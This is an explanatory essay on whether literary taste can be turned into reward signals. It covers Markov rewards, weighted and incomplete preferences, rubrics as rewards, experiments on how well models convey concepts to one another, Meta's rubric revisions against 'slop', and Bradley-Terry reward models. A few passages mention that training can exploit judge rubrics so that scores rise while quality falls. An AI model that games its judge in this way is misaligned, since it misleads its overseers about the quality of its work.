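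Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose one policy reliably earns 5 points, while another earns 11 points half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, yet many people would choose the safe 5. Economists model this caution by making extra points count for less as the total rises. If they take the square root of each total, for example, the safe policy scores about 2.2 and the gamble averages about 1.7. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can't be adjusted in this way. If a second reward ranks all conceivable histories in the same order as the first, its totals differ only by a change of units and a constant. Their proof assumes a discount of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical uses. Silver and colleagues' remark that one number can represent risk aversion is therefore true of a score for whole histories, but it is true of a reward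 for single steps only if the agent's situation includes its running total.

Modal tasks concern what an agent could do, as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can obey without ever returning. In any one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. This matters for open-endedness because people who want a system to keep producing new things care about what it could still do. A reward written for the initial environment may no longer fit once the system has changed that environment.

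In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate had earlier drawn a blunter conclusion from the same three kinds of task. Their disagreement with Bowling and colleagues seems to be mostly about words. Both groups accept that some tasks have no Markov reward, and Bowling and colleagues can reply that each such task breaks one of their axioms or assumptions. The remaining dispute is whether such a task is still a reasonable goal.

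Scoring whole histories removes many of these limits, but not all. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, and one of its examples involves a threshold. Suppose the publisher wants at least a 50 per cent chance that an issue contains a prize-winning story, and doesn't care about raising the chance further. If histories with a prize score higher than those without, the average score keeps rising as the chance goes from 50 to 100 per cent. If they score the same, the system has no incentive to reach 50 per cent. Scoring the policy as a whole does work, with a score of 1 if the chance is at least 50 per cent and 0 otherwise.

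Limits on averages behave in the same way. Bowling and colleagues give an example that breaks independence. Suppose the publisher wants the highest average craft, as long as average originality is at least 5. Policy A averages 6 for craft and 5 for originality, so it beats policy B, which averages 9 and 4 and falls below the limit. If each is mixed half and half with policy C, which averages 5 and 9, A's mixture averages 5.5 and 7, and B's averages 7 and 6.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so B's now beats A's because its craft is higher. A limit on each story causes less trouble, because the magazine can give any story that fails it a score of zero.

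A few rankings cannot be represented even by giving each policy a number. Suppose the publisher ranks policies by average craft and uses average originality only to break ties. Among policies with equal craft, those with more originality need higher numbers, so each level of craft takes up a stretch of the number line, and no two stretches can overlap. Every stretch contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of craft. But averages vary continuously, so there are more levels than fractions. The problem does not arise when single stories get whole marks out of ten, because eleven times the craft mark plus the originality mark gives the right order. Few editors would want to use originality only as a tie-breaker anyway, because that gives up any amount of originality for the slightest gain in craft.

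| Goal | Reward for each step | Average score over whole histories | One number for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comic and one sad story, in either order | Only with memory | Yes | Yes |
| A safe total over a slightly better gamble | Only with memory | Yes | Yes |
| At least an even chance of a prize, no matter how much more | No | No | Yes |
| Average craft first, average originality to break ties | No | No | No |

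The more expressive methods also have drawbacks. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive ones in general, and most existing programs that learn a reward from human feedback assume a Markov reward.

### Craft and originality

Suppose the magazine scores three cover designs for craft and originality, each out of ten. The first is a flawless copy of a familiar style and scores (10, 0). The second is a wild idea badly drawn and scores (0, 10). The third is moderately good at both and scores (4, 4). The art director prefers the third because she can't use a cover that scores zero on either.

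The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. Give craft a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and originality the rest. The three designs then score

$$10w,\qquad 10(1-w),\qquad 4w+4(1-w)=4$$

Whatever *w* is, either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least a half, so one of the first two designs scores at least 5 and no weighting selects the third. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0, 0 and 16, and taking the lower of the two gives 0, 0 and 4, so the third design wins under either rule. A single number can therefore represent the art director's preference, but not if it is a weighted sum of the two scores.

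Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) make this flaw central to *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and colleagues. They point out that weighted sums miss good compromises wherever the best available trade-offs form a dent, as they do here, where (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two designs. This counts against the claim that weighted combinations are enough, but it doesn't show that a single number can't represent the goal. If somebody can rank a finite list of designs from best to worst, each design's position in the ranking can serve as its score.

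Multiplying marks makes sense only if zero means that a design has none of the quality, and a panel's zero may not mean that. If the magazine marked from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the same designs would score 200, 200 and 196, and the third would lose.

The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. Suppose the system picks one of the first two designs by tossing a coin. Its craft and originality scores each average 5, and the product of those averages is 25, which beats the third design's 16. Yet every cover it prints has a product of zero. To avoid rewarding this, the magazine has to multiply each cover's scores first and then average the products. For a publisher who cares about the balance of a year's covers, though, averaging first may be closer to the goal.

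### When neither story is better

The goals discussed so far rank every pair of options, an assumption that is hardest to defend for taste. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference, as when an apple and a banana would satisfy someone equally, from having no preference at all. For the latter, they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. Chang and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz have both used the small-improvement argument to tell the two apart.

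Imagine that the editor has read a ghost story and a satire and prefers neither. The author of the ghost story then repairs one clumsy sentence, and the editor prefers the new version to the old. If the old version and the satire had been equally good, the new version ought to beat the satire. But the editor still has no preference between those two. One better sentence was not what she lacked. In symbols, with G for the ghost story, G⁺ for its improved version and S for the satire, equal scores would require

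$$u(G)=u(S)\ \text{ and }\ u(G^+)>u(G)\quad\Rightarrow\quad u(G^+)>u(S)$$

and the editor rejects the conclusion. Giving G and S different scores fails as well, since she ranks neither above the other. Two numbers have no other way to be related, so no single score fits her judgements, however finely anyone measures. Raz took such options to be incomparable, while Chang holds that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

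The main reply is that the editor does have a complete ranking but doesn't know it. Someone holding a stone in each hand may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a coin to one hand, although both stones have definite weights. On this view, the editor hesitates because they are unsure of a score that exists, and a machine could record that score with a margin of error.

If the editor's ranking is only hidden, rereading and discussion should gradually bring her to a verdict. If she knows both stories thoroughly and still hesitates after quite large improvements to one of them, incomplete preference becomes the better explanation. No amount of hesitation can completely rule out a hidden ranking, though, and there is no weighing scale for stories that could settle the question. Either way, it is a mistake to record her hesitation as a tie, because a system that does so will rank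 the ghost story above the satire as soon as one of its sentences is repaired.

Defenders of completeness also argue that gaps in a ranking can lead someone to trade down to a worse option. The editor might swap the improved ghost story for the satire, and then the satire for the unimproved ghost story, because she has no preference between the satire and either version. She would end up with a worse story than she started with. She can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but then she has to remember what she gave up, and her choices depend on history again.

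### Vectors, sets and roles

Vamplew and colleagues propose a vector reward, which keeps craft, originality and any other objective as separate numbers. Their best argument is that this helps a system adapt when priorities change. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car that has learned from one combined reward must learn again, while one that has learned about time, comfort, safety and fuel separately, and has worked out policies for several trade-offs in advance, can switch policies at once. Separate numbers also make it easier to find out which trade-off led to a bad decision.

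Their evidence from biology is weaker. They point out that animals have separate drives. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and food is worth more to a hungry animal. This shows that animals use many signals, but it doesn't rule out a single score that ranks the outcomes, because a score can depend on how hungry the animal is. They also accept that evolution, which produced all these drives, optimises for reproductive fitness alone.

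An agent that scores outcomes with vectors still needs a rule for choosing between, say, (10, 0) and (4, 4). Vamplew and colleagues would give it a utility function, which usually produces one number. Their dispute with Silver and colleagues is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. It is largely about when to combine the objectives and how freely a person can change the combination later.

A more direct way to represent incomplete preferences is to keep a set of utilities, or scoring rules, and prefer one option to another only if every rule agrees. Here one rule gives craft a weight of 0.7 and originality 0.3, and the other reverses the weights. Bowling and colleagues note that the economist Robert Aumann worked out a utility theory that doesn't require completeness in 1962.

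| Story | Craft | Originality | Score with more weight on craft | Score with more weight on originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost story | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Improved ghost story | 8.5 | 4 | 7.15 | 5.35 |
| Satire | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Both rules rank the improved ghost story above the original but disagree about how either version compares with the satire, which matches the editor's judgements exactly. The set of rules also handles the (4, 4) cover better than any single weighted sum does. Neither rule ranks that cover first, but neither of its rivals beats it under both rules, so a system that discards an option only when a rival beats it under every rule will keep it.

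Somebody still has to choose the rules. If the set is too wide, most pairs go unranked, and if it is too narrow, the rules will seem to agree on pairs that are really in dispute. The system also needs a way to proceed when the rules disagree. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent unsure of the right trade-off should hand the decision back to a person, or shut down safely if nobody is available. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. That may work for rare emergencies, but an editor can't settle thousands of undecided pairs a day.

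Another proposal starts from norms for a role instead of preferences. A good editor, for instance, ought to print nothing plagiarised and give every submission a fair reading. Vamplew and colleagues argue against a single reward with an example that also fits this approach. Programs that trade electricity for households should not submit bluff bids, even when bluffing would earn more. Following such a norm doesn't require maximising a quantity or ranking every pair of options. But many dull stories break no norms. A norm such as "choose work of lasting value" would exclude them, but applying it requires the taste that the norms were meant to replace. Role norms therefore seem better suited to ruling options out than to picking the best of those left, and the magazine would still need scores or an editor to do that.

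### What better measurement could fix

Many complaints about scoring quality are about measurement. Abel and colleagues quote a remark that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork" for a household robot. It is also hard to decide how much a clumsy sentence should count against a story with a fresh idea. Vamplew and colleagues add that designers rarely get a reward right at the first attempt and that priorities change over time. These problems could all arise even if a goal satisfies every axiom. Better evidence about what people want would reduce them without changing the form of the score.

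More evidence can't fix a score that has the wrong form, but a different form often can. Many goals that a Markov reward can't express can be expressed if the reward can use memory of earlier steps, and a product or a minimum can replace a weighted sum. Goals about averages and probabilities may need a number for the whole policy. Among the goals an editor might really hold, incomplete preferences are the clearest case that no single number can represent, though she might have a ranking she hasn't discovered.

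Variety must be scored differently because it is a property of a set. Suppose three stories score 9, 9 and 7, and the two nines are nearly the same story. A system that fills two slots by adding up individual scores will choose both nines. A single number can still represent the editor's goal if it applies to the pair. With a penalty of 5 for near-copies, the two nines together earn 13, while a nine and the seven earn 16. Kumar and colleagues scored a population of simulations much like this, penalising each one's resemblance to its nearest neighbour. Originality is somewhat similar because it depends on what already exists, so a story's originality score goes out of date as soon as the magazine prints another like it.

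## Writing quality down as criteria

To apply a rule that combines craft with originality, somebody must first say what earns a high mark for craft. The most direct way is to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge uses to score an output. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and AI developers now use rubrics to train language models on work that has no answer key. The experiments in this section tested language models alone, in pairs or in workflows whose roles a designer had fixed, but not in self-organising systems.

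### From a checklist to a reward

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check a model's solution and reward it automatically, but a story has no such answer to check against. Developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that the resulting reward is opaque, and propose checklists as a middle ground between a right-or-wrong test and an unexplained preference.

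A person or a model first writes the criteria and gives each a weight. The policy in training then produces an answer, and another language model, the judge, grades it on every criterion. A program combines the grades into one reward. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, use a weighted average:

$$S(r\mid y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

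Here *r* is the answer, *y* the rubric, $w_k$ the weight of criterion *k* and $v_k$ the judge's grade on it, rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer that meets some of the criteria earns partial credit, so the policy can improve before it produces an answer that meets them all. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues), the judge can also consult reference material that the policy never sees.

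According to *rubrics as rewards*, Scale AI's post about the work by Gunjal and colleagues, the best version of the method scored 0.319 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 0.249 for training on a single overall mark. HealthBench grades answers against checklists, so it suits a model trained on checklists.

Rubrics meant to cover all kinds of writing have to be vaguer. Breunig (2025), in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, describes how Moonshot used one copy of its model Kimi K2 to compare pairs of answers from another copy against three rubrics. One criterion favours answers that address the request fully and leave out unnecessary detail, which is sensible for a chatbot but may not suit a comic novel.

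Suppose the magazine's editor writes four criteria for short stories and a model grades two submissions. One is a neat story about a robbery. The other is written as a widower's household inventory, which lists two of everything and never mentions his wife.

| Criterion | Weight | Robbery | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening shows what the main character wants | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Every scene changes the situation | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
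| Earlier details prepare for the ending | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The prose is free of clichés | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.78** | **0.46** |

The editor prefers the inventory because its silence about the wife conveys his grief, which the rubric doesn't cover. She can add a criterion, "the strongest feeling stays unsaid", with a weight of 4. If the robbery scores 0.1 on it and the inventory scores 1, the inventory now wins by 0.61 to 0.59. But an ordinary shopping list also leaves every feeling unsaid. To score the new criterion properly, the judge must distinguish a silence that moves the reader from one that conveys nothing, and that distinction is most of what the editor was trying to explain.

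A weighted average adds to the problem because it treats scenes that change nothing the same way in the robbery, where they are a fault, and in the inventory, where they are the whole point.

### What one model can tell another

The editor may not have found the right words yet, or the right words may not exist. Wittgenstein raised the same doubt about describing the aroma of coffee. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well words can convey the kinds of concept that appear in rubrics from one language model to another.

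In their experiment, one model, the sender, gets an instruction such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" and labels a set of texts yes or no. A second model, the receiver, sees the texts and labels but not the instruction, and tries to write an instruction that would have produced those labels. The sender then applies both instructions to new texts. The agreement between the two sets of new labels measures how much of the concept the receiver recovered.

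Spangher and colleagues measure closeness by mutual information, the number of bits of information one set of labels gives about the other. If yes and no are equally common, perfect agreement gives 1 bit, 90 per cent agreement about 0.53 and chance agreement 0. Transmission was often weak, averaging 0.052 bits in one check on 55 criteria, equivalent to about 63 per cent agreement on evenly split labels. They also planted rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark, to show what a good result looks like under the same conditions. They shuffled labels to measure how much apparent transmission could arise by chance.

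A concept might fail to get through only because the sender's instruction was clumsy. Spangher and colleagues therefore searched for the best wording. They collected short phrases that reliably improve a model's labels ("no filler words", say, for concise writing) and combined the ones that helped. To estimate how many useful phrases the search had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If the search has found *S* different phrases, $f_1$ of them once and $f_2$ of them twice, the estimated total is

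$$\hat N = S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

If a search has found 40 phrases, 12 of them once and 5 of them twice, the estimated total is 51, so about 11 are still missing. When a search keeps turning up the same phrases, it has probably found most of the phrases there are.

They ran the game on 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing, peer review and patents, with every pairing of 14 models that ranged from 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. For each concept they plotted transmission against the models' capability, *z*, which they measured on 240 simple judgements that a program can check. They then fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling *L*, and kept whichever described the points better after a penalty for complexity:

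$$y=a+bz\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(z-z_0)}}$$

The fits sorted the concepts into three groups.

| Group | Concepts | What happens as models improve | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches | 321 | Transmission arrives at the level of the planted rules | A set-up and punchline; a joke that ends with a surprise |
| Rising | 884 | Transmission was still climbing with the best models tested | Coherent worldbuilding; scenes with conflict and change; claims that match their evidence |
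| Bounded | 65 | Transmission levels off below the planted rules | Comic voice; the target of a satire; originality of premise |

Concepts that got through tended to depend on one spot in a text, while rising ones tended to depend on the structure of the whole text. Spangher and colleagues say that the bounded concepts primarily concern identity and social groups, such as a persona that a writer keeps up over many works or a community's in-jokes, but by their own count only 23 per cent do. Another 15 per cent depend on other things outside the text.

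People tend to agree about many of these concepts. Spangher and colleagues looked for earlier studies of human agreement on the 65 bounded concepts and found them for 37. People agreed moderately or well on 28 of those, which is the 76 per cent reported in the paper's abstract. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, trained coders reached 0.82 on whether a television scene is a parody and 0.72 on whom a dark joke targets. Agreement on originality of premise was only 0.19. The 76 per cent is a rough figure, because "moderate" starts at 0.40 and a language model searched for the studies and helped match them to the concepts.

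### Reading the curves forward

The 884 rising concepts are the hopeful part of the result, because stronger models might learn to pass them on. That forecast assumes that transmission will keep following the fitted curves beyond the data. A straight line has no ceiling, so "rising" means only that the data showed no ceiling. The forecast also assumes that simple checkable judgements remain a fair measure of capability, that later models learn in roughly the way these 14 did, and that the search for wordings covered the phrases that matter. The estimate of the best possible wording also rests on an assumption built into its curves, that extra phrases eventually stop helping.

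Spangher and colleagues tested the curves by leaving out the most capable model and predicting its result. The median error was 0.062, or about 9 per cent of the true value. Fitting an S-shaped curve to every concept reduced the error to 0.051, while using only straight lines raised it to 0.075. Every S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so some of the concepts labelled as rising may be closer to levelling off than that label implies. The limits on the bounded group look firmer, because GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, still left all 65 concepts below the planted rules. The grouping of individual concepts is less certain. When the analysis was repeated on resampled data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60 per cent chance of landing in the same group.

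Successful transmission doesn't show that the models share the human concept. A sender that calls every long joke funny can pass on its rule perfectly. In the domains with human labels, instructions that were transmitted more successfully also tended to match those labels better, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.68. But among the 679 reaching or rising concepts for which human studies exist, people agree poorly on 53 per cent. One is how much a joke makes people laugh, where human agreement is 0.12. Different models could give consistent marks on a rubric line about this even though people have no settled judgement of it.

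### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use but can't put into words. A cook who can tell by smell when the onions are ready has it, and can pass it on by having an apprentice stand at the stove. The sociologist Harry Collins added a collective kind, which people acquire by living in a community and following its changing habits. Spangher and colleagues see their bounded concepts as examples of this collective kind.

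If so, examples might convey what instructions can't. They tested this on 449 concepts by adding four labelled examples to the sender's instruction. Transmission rose by an average of 0.006 bits with two of the models and fell slightly with three smaller ones. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help with the bounded concepts either. But the sender had labelled all those examples itself, so they reflected only distinctions it could already make. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about examples chosen by a good critic.

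In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model (8 billion parameters) reproduce each expert's exact scores for business proposals. The nine experts, who specialised in language technology or the IT industry, had scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. They then answered a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for scoring several examples as they did.

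One of their methods edits the model's weights directly, using a few scored proposals and a description of the expert. When they added an expert's criteria to the description of that expert's background, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed level for one and rose for one. The worst fall was from 31.7 to 18.3 per cent. Adding the experts' reasoning as well didn't restore the accuracy. In a separate test, a prompt that included a few proposals with the expert's scores beat one without them for all nine. The two tests used different methods, so they don't directly compare scored examples with written explanations, but the scores seem to have contained information that the explanations left out.

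The experts filled in the questionnaire after the original scoring, so they may have misdescribed what they do. They were also inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores were the same, although none had moved by more than one point. All the percentages Lin and colleagues give for this check are whole eighths, so the sample may have been tiny. Accuracy also varied with the quality being judged, averaging 36 per cent for technical validity, which a reader can largely judge from the proposal, and 4 per cent for innovativeness, which depends on what already exists. The study used a single small model and nine experts, so it can't show that a stronger model would fail in the same way.

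### Rubrics learned from verdicts

If experts are better at choosing than at explaining their choices, a model could write the explanation for them. Lv and colleagues did this for the long research reports that AI systems compile from web searches. Sixteen experts compared pairs of reports on more than 5,000 questions. Three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better. A language model then learned to write a rubric for each question. It earned reward when its rubric gave the experts' choice the higher score, and more if another model rated the rubric as sound. A rubric in an unusable format incurred a penalty.

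On pairs that the generator had not seen, Lv and colleagues counted how often each kind of rubric put the experts' choice first:

| Rubric | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% |
| Criteria GPT-5 wrote for each question | 60.8% |
| Criteria from the trained generator | 65.7% |

The general criteria did slightly worse than chance. Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports on each question, and criteria such as "well organised" presumably fit both.

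Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit and conclude that their generator has closed most of the gap. The true limit may be much higher, because the generator has to predict the majority verdict of three experts, which varies less than a single expert's. If about 83 per cent of experts favoured the same report in each pair, two experts would agree about 71 per cent of the time, but a majority of three would pick the favourite about 92 per cent of the time. The limit would be as low as 71 per cent only if experts were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the rest.

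The generator's rubrics also worked as a training reward. A report-writing system trained on them scored 49.3 on a public benchmark, compared with 43.4 when trained on GPT-5's rubrics and 41.8 with no such training. Language models graded the reports on that benchmark, so the gain is in model-assigned scores. The experts agreed with each other least on questions about the arts.

### Meta's attempt to stop rewarding slop

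People call fluent but empty machine writing "slop", and a judge that rates it highly will train a model to write more of it. In September 2026, researchers at Meta published a post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI*, that showed how often this could happen. According to Novaknown's news report on the post, *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. Model judges then chose between the replacement and the original.

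The judges preferred the machine's version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for the task first, the machine's version scored higher every time. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several known biases of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and for whichever comes first. Meta's researchers had kept the lengths within about 15 per cent of each other and shown each pair in both orders, so neither bias explains much of the result. They found that breadth and polish earned marks under the rubrics, while human authors lost marks for things they had left out on purpose. The inventory story lost marks in much the same way.

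Other tests suggest that model judges handle slop badly. In *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer preferred human prose to a model's rewrites in 90 per cent of blind comparisons. A model judge preferred the human prose in 5 per cent of cases. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that capable reasoning models could not reliably identify slop in a text, and that standard automatic measures of coherence and fluency did not capture human annotators' preferences.

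Meta's remedy, RL-XAR, changes the instructions a model follows when it writes rubrics. The researchers collect passages by experts, generate machine alternatives, and revise the instructions until the experts' passages score higher. They then train a writing model on the new rubrics and look for weaknesses in its output. In an early trial with 13 papers, machine text initially scored 4.2 points higher than human text on the held-out papers. Human text was ahead by the fourth revision and led by 2.76 points after the seventh. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 9.6 on paper sections, against a human standard of 10, on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. On Wikipedia articles it improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

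Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work with "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". The supporting evidence includes 38 comparisons in which people judged the model's writing from before and after training. Researchers comparing versions of sections from their own papers preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons, and readers of stories preferred it in 19 of 20. These margins are too wide to be luck, so the training did improve the writing. But the comparisons didn't test whether readers would choose the machine's text over a person's, and the scores that put it near the human standard come from Meta's own rubrics, which the researchers concede may favour their model.

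The method also assumes that the expert's passage is always the better one. A rubric might separate the two passages by rewarding signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality, such as unevenness or a missing summary. Having readers compare the trained model's text with the originals could help settle this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), a longer paper from Meta that Weston co-wrote, describes the aim more cautiously as improving the text that models generate.

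### Open to correction

The best argument for rubrics is that people can read and fix them. Meta's researchers could see that their first rubrics penalised omission, so they changed the instructions. If the same fault had been in a reward model's weights, they would have seen only odd scores. People can also argue about a written criterion, which suits the view that judgements of taste can't be proved and so need persuasion. An author who thinks "every scene changes the situation" is a bad rule can say so, and perhaps convince the editor.

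Detail seems to matter when people write down what they want. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes an AI agent that builds tests for other agents, where a lower score means a harder and therefore more useful test. Without human direction, the agent built a test on which the main solver scored 90. The solver scored 84.4 when a person gave the agent one sentence of direction, and 43.5 when the agent had a detailed written specification. The specification came with a selection of sources, so the lower score can't be attributed to the wording alone.

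You can read a rubric without knowing how a judge model applies it. The criterion "The prose is free of clichés" is clear, but what the judge counts as a cliché is as hidden as anything in a reward model. Training can exploit the difference between the written criterion and the judge's interpretation of it. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, warned in September 2026 that a judge's scores can keep rising while true quality declines.

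The evidence that part of taste is tacit is weaker than it looks, because Spangher and colleagues tested what models can tell one another and Lin and colleagues tested one small model. It still counts against treating a rubric as a full statement of the goal. Only about 5 per cent of the concepts in the articulation experiment were bounded, but that figure doesn't reflect their importance. Those 65 concepts include comic voice and originality of premise, and an editor may choose a story for either one alone.

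The magazine can use both by asking the editor for her verdict before she sees the rubric's score. When the two differ widely, she can look for a missing criterion, add it and check whether the revised rubric does better on stories it has not scored. If several attempts fail, as they may with the widower's inventory, she has reason to make that part of the decision herself.

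## Learning to judge quality from people's comparisons

An editor may prefer one story to another without being able to explain why. Given thousands of such choices from her and her colleagues, a model can learn to predict which of two new stories they would prefer. Because this requires no written criteria, the model could in principle pick up distinctions that a rubric leaves out. The main tests so far have used output from single language and image models, not from self-organising systems.

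### Choosing instead of marking

People who are asked for marks instead of comparisons use the scale differently from one another. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to flag images in which an image generator had added things the brief didn't call for. The share of images that each designer flagged as major failures ranged from 3 to 26 per cent, although the designers in each group of five saw the same images.

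Comparisons avoid much of the disagreement caused by differences in raters' strictness, because a strict designer and a lenient one can still agree on which of two images is better. But a choice doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether both options are bad. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, point out that making people choose between two poor texts does little to improve a model. A forced choice also records a preference when someone has none, for example between a ghost story and a satire.

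A compromise is to collect ratings but compare only those from the same person. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, where scientists rated machine-written hypotheses from 1 to 9.

### From choices to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard method for turning choices into scores in 1952. Their model gives each story a score *s*. The probability that someone prefers story A to story B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

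$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad s_A-s_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Gaps add up, so if people also prefer B to C 75 per cent of the time, A should lead C by 2 ln 3, which is ln 9, and people should prefer A to C nine times in ten. If they prefer A much less often than that, a single score per story doesn't describe these readers' preferences. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

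Bradley and Terry's method ranks a fixed list of items. A reward model extends it to items that nobody has compared, by using a neural network that reads a request and a text and returns a score. For each recorded choice, training calculates a loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\ln P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

The loss is 0.69 if the network scores both stories equally, 0.29 if it scores the chosen story higher by ln 3, and 1.39 if it scores the chosen story lower by ln 3. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over many choices.

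People often disagree about a pair. Suppose a share *q* of them chose A, and write *d* for the gap *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> and *P* for the probability it implies. The average loss for the pair, and its slope as the gap changes, are

$$L(d)=-q\ln P-(1-q)\ln(1-P),\qquad \frac{dL}{dd}=P-q$$

The slope is zero when *P* equals *q*, so training pushes the predicted probability toward the share of votes. If A won six votes in ten, the best-fitting gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

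Some reward models depart from this method. Bao and colleagues added a term that favours a wider gap between the model's scores when a scientist's two marks were further apart. A generative reward model writes an analysis of both texts before judging them.

### The same votes from different readers

Suppose two large audiences compare the ghost story with the satire, and each reader votes once. In the first audience, every reader is unsure and would pick the ghost story six times in ten if asked repeatedly. In the second, six readers in ten always pick the ghost story and the rest always pick the satire.

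| | Every reader is unsure | Two settled camps |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the ghost story | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted gap in score | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two different readers agree | 52% | 52% |
| One reader gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

Both audiences produce the same pooled votes and so the same fitted scores, and a million more single votes would not tell them apart. Yet a publisher should treat them differently. If the magazine prints only the ghost story, unsure readers lose little, but four in ten readers in the divided audience get the story they reliably like less. The magazine could please everyone in that audience by printing both.

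The magazine could find out which audience it has by asking the same people again. It could also record who chose what across many pairs and check whether readers who agree on one pair tend to agree on others. A reward model trained on pooled votes has neither kind of information. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about designers, whose disagreement could reflect careless ratings, a weak shared preference or groups with incompatible tastes.

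### General-purpose judges

Researchers usually test a judge on new pairs and count how often it picks the output that people preferred. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a test designed to separate taste from error detection. They had 20 language models answer creative-writing requests in English and Chinese, and removed answers with serious language errors, factual errors or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators marked the remaining texts from 0 to 3. The test consists of 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the marks differed by at least one point. It therefore leaves out many close calls, and doesn't show how often people would agree on an ordinary pair.

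Four conventional reward models, which return only a score, averaged 52.7 per cent, and fourteen general language models averaged 53.9 per cent. Reward models can reach 95 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions, so they seem to have learned mainly to spot errors.

The paper's abstract gives 81.8 per cent for generative reward models, but only one of the three reached that score, and only in English. It scored 73.3 per cent in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50 and 63 per cent across the two languages. All three write out their reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain the best result.

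Ying and colleagues also conclude that judges are unstable across genres, partly because conventional reward models scored anywhere from 18 to 82 per cent on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contains only 11 pairs. A judge that guessed would get two or fewer of them right about one time in 30, so a few extreme scores are likely with 21 judges and many genres. Two of the conventional models also have almost identical English scores in every genre, which may be a copying error. If so, it would affect the 52.7 per cent average.

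Existing automated judges did no better on graphic design. Zhu and colleagues used four image generators to make posters, logos and other designs. One group of five designers rated style, including typography and colour harmony, and another rated how closely the images followed a written description. Each group also gave an overall preference, which brought the total to nine criteria, with 80 briefs for each. Nine existing automated judges agreed with the majority of designers between 49.9 and 54.3 per cent of the time. The best had learned from more than 640,000 human comparisons of machine-made images, few of which were designs.

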